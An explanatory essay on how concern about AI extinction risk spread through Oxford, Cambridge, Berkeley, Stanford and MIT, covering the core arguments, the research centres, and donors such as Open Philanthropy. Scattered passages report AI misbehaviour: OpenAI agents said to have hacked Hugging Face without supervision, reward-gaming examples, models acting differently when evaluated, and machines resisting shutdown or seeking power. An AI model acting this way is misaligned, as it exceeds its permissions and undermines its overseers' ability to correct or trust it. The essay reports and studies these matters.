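# How concern about AI catastrophe spread through elite universities

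## What the concern is, and which groups took part

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its own future. In the mid-2000s, few people outside a small circle of philosophers and some online forums took it seriously. Twenty years later, Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley, Stanford, Harvard and MIT had research centres, courses or student groups that addressed it. An early sign of this change came in 2018, when Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change, joined the epidemiologist Stephen Luby to plan a freshman class at Stanford on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected students to worry about AI-powered surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but the Anchorage Daily News reported that some of them were more concerned that an AI as smart as a human could destroy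 mankind. Almost 100 students took the first class in 2019, although the teachers had expected 40, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020).

The worry long predates the class. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*). Later writers added a step-by-step argument for this worry and a community to work on it.

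### The argument in outline

The machine in these scenarios does not have to be conscious or hostile. In the standard example, a system whose only goal is to make paper clips wipes out humanity because people and the things they need stand in the way of making more.

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one of the leading versions of the case for concern, as six claims about the years up to 2070. The claims are that (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that make plans and carry them out; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people; (5) this will grow until all of humanity is disempowered; and (6) that outcome will be an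 existential catastrophe. Another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), lays out these claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and disputes the third and fourth.

The concern starts from the possibility that AI systems may become more capable than people. Developers have a strong financial incentive to build such systems, because an agent that can carry out complex plans can replace human labour. Sceptics doubt that this ability would give AI power over the physical world, where machines still need people to build and run things. "Too many humans in the loop," Edwards said in 2023, and he expected that to hold for 20 or 30 years. His forecast looks less safe now, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, while operating outside human supervision. Hacking a company is very far from ending humanity,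 but people can no longer assume that someone is always supervising AI agents.

Next, the goals of such systems may differ from ours. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and it is hard partly because developers reward what they can measure. Thorstad recounts a case in which developers trained a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. In another case, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but denies that they prove much, because a system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned, yet harmless. The argument requires a system that gives almost no weight to the disempowerment of everyone alive.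 He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would infect all living people with tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand instructions better than people assumed in the old thought experiments. It is weaker evidence about how models will act, since a model can answer a hypothetical question well and still act otherwise. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* notes that models have acted differently when they appeared to know they were being evaluated.

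The last step in the argument is that such systems may resist correction. This claim rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A robot that "cares" only about fetching coffee has a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. More resources and options would also help it reach its goal. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a system that manages a company's supply chain might gather resources and keep its options open without "wanting" power in any human sense.

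Thorstad objects that an agent may find something useful and still not do whatever it takes to get it. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tested the idea with a formal model. He imagined an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value given its goals, and drew those goals at random because we don't know what they would be. He concluded that the claim about power contains some truth but often predicts little, because we cannot always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case people fear, so the result offers sceptics only limited reassurance.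 *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the argument as credible on current research but not yet shown to be sound, which seems about right.

Carlsmith makes each of his six claims conditional on the ones before it, so the chance of catastrophe by this route is the product of the six probabilities. This partly explains why careful people reach such different estimates. Someone who gives every step 80 percent arrives at about 26 percent overall, while someone who gives every step 60 percent arrives at less than 5 percent.

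People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI ends badly their P(doom). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He has a point, because no record of past cases supports Hubinger's figure. It is useful as a sign of how worried a well-placed expert is, but it does not measure the risk. In the same article, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a prominent voice on AI safety, says that the fear of extinction does not apply to current systems and that he expects more danger from people misusing AI over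 the next year or two.

### The groups and what they care about

Philosophers gave the concern its vocabulary. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. The definition in Bostrom (2012), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, covers anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. It therefore includes cases where civilisation survives but stagnates for ever, or reaches its full technological powers in a hopelessly flawed form. The Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to.

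Bostrom argues for caring about extinction because of the number of future lives at stake. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war also prevents every later generation. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least ten million billion lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, in expectation, 100 million lives. This calculation depends on counting a future life as equal to a present one, and on somebody being able to tell which actions change the risk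 by so little. Bostrom concedes that much of the risk lies in speculative scenarios whose probabilities can't be estimated precisely by any rigorous method.

The online rationalists, a loose community that tries to reason better about evidence and probability, with forums such as LessWrong, came to the subject differently. The debate about superhuman AI goes back to online forums of the 1990s. Its best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first believed that such an AI would be friendly, but later concluded that it could lead to human extinction and popularised that worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who shared this worry built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

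Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and expected-value reasoning to decide how to do the most good. At first it focused mostly on poverty. William MacAskill, one of its founders, describes in Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022) how he began by giving over 10 percent of his income to global health charities. He founded Giving What We Can, which encourages others to donate, and co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises students on careers with a large social impact. Over time he adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many effective altruists made the same shift, ranking AI higher among their causes and global poverty lower.

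People do not have to be longtermists to worry about AI catastrophe, though. Anyone who believes Hubinger's figure has enough reason to worry for the sake of people already alive. Luby, who finds the arguments about AI persuasive, says nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

Machine-learning researchers turned the philosophers' worry into engineering problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the technical agenda to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered harmful side effects, systems that game their rewards, the supervision of work too complex for people to check, safe trial and error, and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can work on any of these without having a view on extinction, which made the field easier to enter. Some of the most eminent machine-learning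 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have since warned of catastrophe themselves.

AI ethics is the research community that deals mainly with documented harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) contrasts AI safety, which formed around the danger of extinction, with research on fair machine learning, which formed around the danger of inequality. It traces the growth of fair machine learning research to cases such as the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of racial disparities in software that courts use when deciding on pretrial detention. Safety researchers tend to see a badly specified goal where ethics researchers tend to ask whose goals the system serves. Some in AI ethics also make what can be called the diversion claim, that concern about AI catastrophe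 takes attention, money, talent or regulation away from present harms.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the term "AI safety" should cover all work that aims to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, but they show that many people in the field reserve it for catastrophic risks from future systems. This narrower usage has become common enough that "AI safety", without qualification, means the community concerned chiefly with catastrophe.

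Rationalists and effective altruists (EAs) mixed from the start, and their memberships overlap more than those of any other groups involved. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became essential reading in EA circles. Some machine-learning researchers came to the concern through those circles, and others did so independently. Together these people form an epistemic community, a network that shares values and standards for what counts as knowledge, and whose expertise policymakers may draw on.

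AI ethics is more separate from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Yet by their keyword count, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, likewise found common ground on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance across 3,550 papers. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of two academic conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added to an existing collection by gathering papers from some 35 laboratories, institutes and other bodies, including AI companies.

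### From a circle to a public alarm

Much of the growth came from deliberate field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and placing people to enlarge a field. The largest funder of this work in AI safety has been Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. On campus, field-building usually happens through student AI safety groups, which teach about AI risk and help members move into related research or policy work.

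Many of the best-known groups are at elite universities, meaning highly selective research universities with strong recruitment ties to government, finance or technology firms. Luby had Stanford's position in mind when he proposed his class. He said the university was "training leaders for the future" and ought to take such risks seriously.

| Period | Phase |
|---|---|
| From 2005 | First research centres, beginning with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
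| From about 2016 | Major philanthropy, as Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority |
| From about 2021 | Student AI safety groups |
| From November 2022 | Mass attention after the release of ChatGPT |
| September 2026 | Public alarm |

The alarm of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post on X had drawn 164.8 million views by the time Tom's Guide wrote about it. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who read such warnings on her phone after dropping her children off at elementary school, and stopped a block away. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, dismissed the doomsday arguments as science fiction and added that they help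 the companies recruit. But by November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, had reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

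## How research centres and professors gave the subject academic standing

In the early 2000s, an academic who wanted to study human extinction had no department to apply to. Grant panels were little help, because they favour research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a place in an existing discipline. Sandberg (2024), one of the first researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute started with none of these.

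The subject entered several universities in much the same way. An established academic took an interest, and an outside donor then paid for a few researchers, who did not have to convince a grant panel. The university gave the group a name and premises, and people could then hold jobs at Oxford or Cambridge studying how the world might end. The researchers wrote papers that other academics could cite, taught students, and took on postdocs, junior researchers on short contracts who would later apply for posts elsewhere. Endorsements from eminent scientists known for other work, such as Geoffrey Hinton, came last, and they gave heads of department who would have dismissed the topic in 2005 less reason to do so.

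### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford over £70 million, the university's largest gift up to then, according to the journalist Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Nick Bostrom, who had come to Oxford as a postdoc, heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office, and a small part of the gift funded FHI for three years. An existing centre for practical ethics shared its offices with FHI.

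At first FHI gained standing largely through work on subjects other than AI catastrophe. Its first major project, which the EU funded, was about the ethics of human enhancement. Besides Bostrom, FHI had only three salaried researchers, and Sandberg writes that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books.

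Some of the work showed that a speculative risk could be studied with ordinary academic tools. The Earth's long survival is little evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to observe it otherwise. Bostrom and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, avoided this problem in a 2005 paper in *Nature* by using the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the disasters are rare.

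Sandberg, Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand examined a different problem, the chance that a risk assessment is itself mistaken. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one in a billion chance of destroying the planet, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their theory or arithmetic is wrong. The chance of error then matters far more than the calculated risk, and the calculation is much less reassuring than it seemed. These papers were respectable contributions to the study of risk, but they did not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the second gives reason to be wary of any precise estimate.

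AI became the main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 and held conferences on the subject. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at one in 2011, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another in 2013. Many AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences, where those researchers would review their work. Ough credits Jan Leike, a former member, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

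The success of Bostrom's book brought in more money and people. From 2018 a Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Martin had funded it for three years, and by then it had lasted well over a decade. Eight of its people gave evidence or talks to the British parliament over the years, and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations.

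### Cambridge, MIT, Berkeley and Stanford

When FHI closed in 2024, Haggstrom (2024), a Swedish statistician and friend of Sandberg's, consoled readers by listing institutes that FHI had helped to inspire, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts.

The Cambridge centre had famous founders before it had premises or long-term funding. Huw Price held the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, Martin Rees was one of Britain's best-known astrophysicists, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Skype. They announced the centre in November 2012 without either premises or long-term funding, and were still working on both nine months later, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI, where he had been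 the administrator. By June 2022 the centre had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

Few people were involved at this stage, and they knew each other well. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Bostrom, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Price and Russell together in Berlin in September 2014, after a biosecurity workshop at the German Foreign Ministry. These contacts helped the subject spread quickly, but they also meant that anyone counting centres across universities in 2014 was partly counting the same people more than once.

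The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that has never been part of MIT, so the university did not have to decide whether the subject deserved a centre. The institute's link to MIT is Tegmark, who founded it in 2014 with Tallinn and others. It held conferences and gave out grants, as a learned society might do for an established subject. Its best-known conferences were in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from its first round of grants.

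Berkeley was different because its centre's founder, Russell, was a senior computer scientist working in his own field. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook for AI students, and Conn (2016) describes him in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* as an increasingly strong advocate for AI safety. The centre opened in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Open Philanthropy explained that it made the grant because an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and would make the topic easier for researchers to learn about and work on.

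*The Off-Switch Game*, one of the centre's first papers, shows what a computer scientist could add. The coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off is certain about its goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell instead studied a robot that is unsure what people want and can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the paper to November 2016.

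Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or -8 to a person. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows what she wants will allow the good action and stop the bad one, which is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off. The argument fails if the robot is certain about its goal, and it weakens if the person is a poor judge. But the old worry that a machine would resist being switched off had become a problem whose assumptions a graduate student could change and test without believing that AI would end the world.

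Hadfield-Menell later became an assistant professor of computer science at MIT. Subjects normally spread between universities through such appointments, which do not depend on a special institute.

The subject entered Stanford through teaching. Stephen Luby wrote to Paul Edwards proposing a course on preventing human extinction while Edwards was still living in Ann Arbor, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). The course was in its second year when the pandemic emptied the campus. Rashid Al-Abri, a first-year student who could not get home to Oman, told Stanford News that the threat from pandemics had become easier to imagine.

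The class led to a degree track called "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions" and to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction*. The track also covers disasters that would not threaten the whole species, such as a large earthquake in the Bay Area. The initiative at first involved around 20 undergraduates. An institute for international studies hosted it, and its partners included the university's programme in science, technology and society, its global health centre and the local effective altruism community.

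Open Philanthropy granted the initiative $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. It also gave Stanford $250,000 for Luby and Edwards to expand student research and invite speakers. The initiative later held an annual conference and sponsored a student AI safety group.

The Stanford initiative, however, covers more than AI. Its course list includes an introduction to AI safety beside the class on extinction, but Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* page lists nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and extreme climate change among its concerns and does not mention AI by name. The page includes publications from 2025 and still names the initiative as a partner. The two founders also disagree about AI. By 2023 Luby had rearranged the order of his lessons on AI to help students see imminent risks, while Edwards still considered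 climate change a bigger threat than AI, according to an article in the Anchorage Daily News.

### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of May 2023

Russell was a respected advocate for the concern in computer science, but he had been making the case for years, and his colleagues could treat it as his particular interest. In 2023 two researchers whose work on deep learning had made the new AI systems possible joined him. Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in March that called for a pause in AI development, and Hinton left Google in May to warn about the technology. Both had received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their deep learning work.

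On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit whose stated aims include field-building, organised the statement to show worried experts how many others shared their concern. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists in the world. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then working at Meta, did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted.

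The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists signatories' posts, which show where the academics among them worked. At least 290 or so academics signed, including some who did so after the launch. The numbers below are minimums and count Eva Vivalt twice because she had posts at both Oxford and Toronto.

| University | Academic signatories, at least | Link to one of the five centres |
|---|---|---|
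| Oxford | 17 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Toronto | 15 | None |
| Stanford | 12 | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative |
| MIT | 12 | Future of Life Institute, through Tegmark |
| Harvard | 10 | None |
| Berkeley | 9 | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Cambridge | 8 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |

Toronto had none of the five centres, yet it supplied more signatories than Cambridge, which had housed one for over ten years. Hinton taught at Toronto, and ten of its 15 signatories are listed as AI scientists. Only one of Harvard's ten, a visiting professor, is listed that way, and the others include three law professors and an astrophysicist. Much of the academic support seems to have come from computer scientists who had watched the technology improve, or who trusted colleagues who had, and who did not need an institute for existential risk to persuade them.

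Oxford's 17 also include many people from outside the usual circle. At least five had ties to FHI, effective altruism or the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre for big-picture questions. The other twelve worked in fields such as engineering, physics, law and computer science. All three philosophers in the count were among the five with ties. Three people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits with what was happening between FHI and the philosophers at the time.

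A signature on such a short statement is only limited evidence of what the person believes. The statement doesn't mention a probability, a date or a policy, so it could be signed both by someone who thinks the chance of extinction this century is one percent and by someone who expects extinction within ten years. Each of these universities also employs thousands of academics, and signatories chose themselves, so the list cannot show what a typical professor thought. Surveys of AI researchers are better suited to that. The list does show that by the summer of 2023 a scientist could express the concern in public alongside eminent colleagues.

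It is harder to tell whether the endorsements changed minds. At Stanford, Edwards noticed growing interest among the faculty in 2023, and students were discussing AI safety in the corridors of the computer science building after Hinton left Google. But ChatGPT had come out only six months before Hinton left, and Edwards said he made room for the subject because new models were being released so rapidly. The new systems may well have persuaded both the famous scientists and the colleagues who seemed to follow them.

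### Why Oxford closed its institute

While the subject was gaining support elsewhere, FHI, its first academic home, was falling apart. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, roughly the equivalent of a department at other universities, and the two got on badly. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's administrators had a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it had once taken to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

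The faculty also had complaints about FHI, whose staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI and had no obvious reason to flatter the university, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". These matters are petty, but an administrator who deals with them every week may come to see a group as more trouble than it is worth.

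FHI and Oxford's philosophy faculty disagreed about what good work looks like. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals that other academics cited, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and across disciplines, but he thought the faculty was used to hiring someone for a field such as ancient philosophy and replacing them only when they retired 40 years later.

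In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, the largest gift in the faculty's history. Much of it went unspent because the faculty could process few new hires and then, in 2020, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. During the pandemic a donor offered an FHI researcher money for outside software engineers to expand a project that forecast the spread of the virus, but the university's rules made the offer too difficult to accept. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but this was poorly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the scholars programme, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

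In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom wrote to an online mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while explaining how others would hear such a claim. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a longtermist turned critic, found the message, and on 9 January 2023 Bostrom published it himself with an apology. He repudiated the email and called it disgusting. He did not say whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, saying the question was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism had roots in eugenics. Some FHI staff found the apology insensitive, and the AI safety group at Stanford stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence*.

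The email is good evidence of what Bostrom wrote at 23, and it is fair to judge him now by his apology, but neither has any bearing on whether an AI system might resist being switched off. Academic standing depends partly on people, though, and a subject that owed so much to Bostrom was bound to suffer when his reputation did. The university suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

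By then little of FHI remained. Its senior staff had discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or leaving Oxford, but none of these plans succeeded. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who had come to ask for his computer. The institute closed on 16 April and Bostrom left Oxford, Daily Nous reported that week in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*.

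The university told Bostrom that it lacked the administrative capacity to run FHI and that the email played no part in the decision. In public it said only that it regularly reviews its structures and that it recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Former staff suspect that the faculty wanted to get rid of them. They may be right, but nearly all the detailed testimony is theirs, since the faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough. Sandberg, who warns that his own history is not impartial, concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

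The philosophers do not seem to have rejected the whole subject. The best evidence is the Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty, also dealt with the long-run future, and was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. He describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to recognise as scholarship. This suggests that the faculty could tolerate research on the long-run future if the researchers behaved like members of a philosophy department.

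### Inside the departments or beside them

FHI's influence outlasted it mainly through people who left the university. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By the time of the 2023 statement, the team's founder, Allan Dafoe, was at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, another early member, was at OpenAI, and so was Leike. Oxford could not easily have kept them all, because FHI had to follow the university's pay scales, and Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person from a discipline other than philosophy.

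This drift towards companies and non-profits made the work faster and gave researchers access to the newest AI systems. It also weakened one of the main reasons for having a university centre, which is that tenured professors can say a company's product is dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated, without losing their jobs. The company's employees have less freedom to do so, as do people whose non-profit depends on one donor.

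Some people in the movement did not try hard to win over the faculty. When Gabriel Mukobi, a student, announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in 2022, he wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who did not share its concerns, to protect its reputation. Edwards was uneasy about how much of the discussion took place on online forums where academics did not take part.

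On the whole, the centres worked alongside departments more than they persuaded them to take up the subject. FHI was part of a philosophy faculty for 19 years without convincing it, and Stanford's initiative was based in international studies. Berkeley is the main exception, but Russell was already a leading member of the department he needed to convince. The departments that took up the subject were mostly in computer science. They worked on the parts that resembled their own field, such as how to give a machine the right goal or ensure it keeps accepting correction, and left the arguments about the value of future generations to others.

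By the summer of 2023, Stanford students had been running their own seminar on AI safety for course credit. Edwards said that a new postdoc would soon teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class", rather than one taught by students or outside experts.

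## Who paid, how much, and for what

Few of the research centres and student groups could have grown as they did on ordinary university money. A few donors, most of whom had made their fortunes in technology, paid for them, and the largest gave through Open Philanthropy. By October 2016, Open Philanthropy had given a total of about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and grantmakers, estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, the year it became Coefficient Giving.

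### Why donors chose this cause

Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge fund employee who led Open Philanthropy, made the case for funding work on AI risk in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged causes by how important they were, how neglected they were and whether money could make progress on them. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He expected the results to be good on the whole, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. But the stakes were so high that even a small reduction in the risk seemed very valuable.

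The cause also looked neglected. Only a few organisations worked on it, most of them had links to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. Elon Musk had paid for most of a three-year grants programme at the Future of Life Institute, but by 2016 he was putting his time and a lot of his money into OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, gave a similar reason in a 2023 statement to the Washington Post. He said that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that others were giving the theoretical risks too little attention, partly because they seemed speculative.

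Karnofsky's biggest doubt was whether anyone could do useful work on a technology that might be 20 or even 100 years away, so he chose to fund people as well as projects. Research might prove useless, but the people who had trained on it would still be there when the technology arrived. His plans included "pipeline building", which meant fellowships and similar programmes to produce more people who understood both machine learning and its risks. His colleague Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI, conceded in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that growing the field might be the wrong strategy, but said that growth could at least be measured. This is a danger as well as an advantage, because a funder can easily count new researchers but cannot count the catastrophes they prevent.

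Students were a cheap way to grow the field. In 2022 Bergal and Zabel of Open Philanthropy described a survey of people doing the work they valued most. The respondents divided the credit for their careers among everything connected to effective altruism that had influenced them, such as organisations, books and articles. Effective altruism groups got 6 to 7 percent of the credit. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of that went to student groups, or only about 4 or 5 percent of the total, but student groups cost very little to run.

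Zabel also gave an example about organisers' pay. She was fairly confident that paying an organiser $35 an hour instead of $20 would be worth the money if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average, leaving aside risks such as bad publicity. For someone who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the higher rate would cost an extra $6,750. Paying that for a one-in-twenty chance implies that a very strong group is worth at least $135,000 more than an average one. She estimated that an average group might have fewer than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

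Kairos, a field-building organisation that now pays for many student groups, assumes that the most talented people achieve far more than the rest. Selective universities appeal to a funder with that view, and Kairos plans to start new groups at "top universities". Graduates of such universities also often go on to influential posts. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy set out to build a supply of young people who would join leading companies and press for change from the inside.

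Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber", with his advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his views. To check, his team asked 35 AI researchers outside their usual circle to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics. By the time he wrote, 25 had agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This is only mildly reassuring, because some of the prominent researchers they thought most likely to object had declined, and most of those who talked had not spent much time on the question.

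### The main donors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund Coefficient Giving through their foundation, Good Ventures. AI is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports more than $4 billion in giving since 2014, for causes including global health, farm animal welfare and housing.

Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 and made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a round in which six assessors each estimated, for every applicant, how much good another dollar would do as the grant grew. A computer program then took the assessors in turn and gave each one's next portion of money to the applicant that assessor valued most. One assessor could therefore support a project that the other five disliked. The fund's 2026 grants include $30,000 for a conference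 on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics, which suggests that applicants need not write about extinction to get money.

Musk's funding mattered most at the beginning, and it went through the Future of Life Institute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later gave the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. By 2023 the institute was supplying money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to distribute.

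Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly one of effective altruism's largest donors. His FTX Future Fund began making grants in early 2022, and AI was one of its main funding areas. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients lost money they had planned around. The bankruptcy estate later demanded that others return money they had already received.

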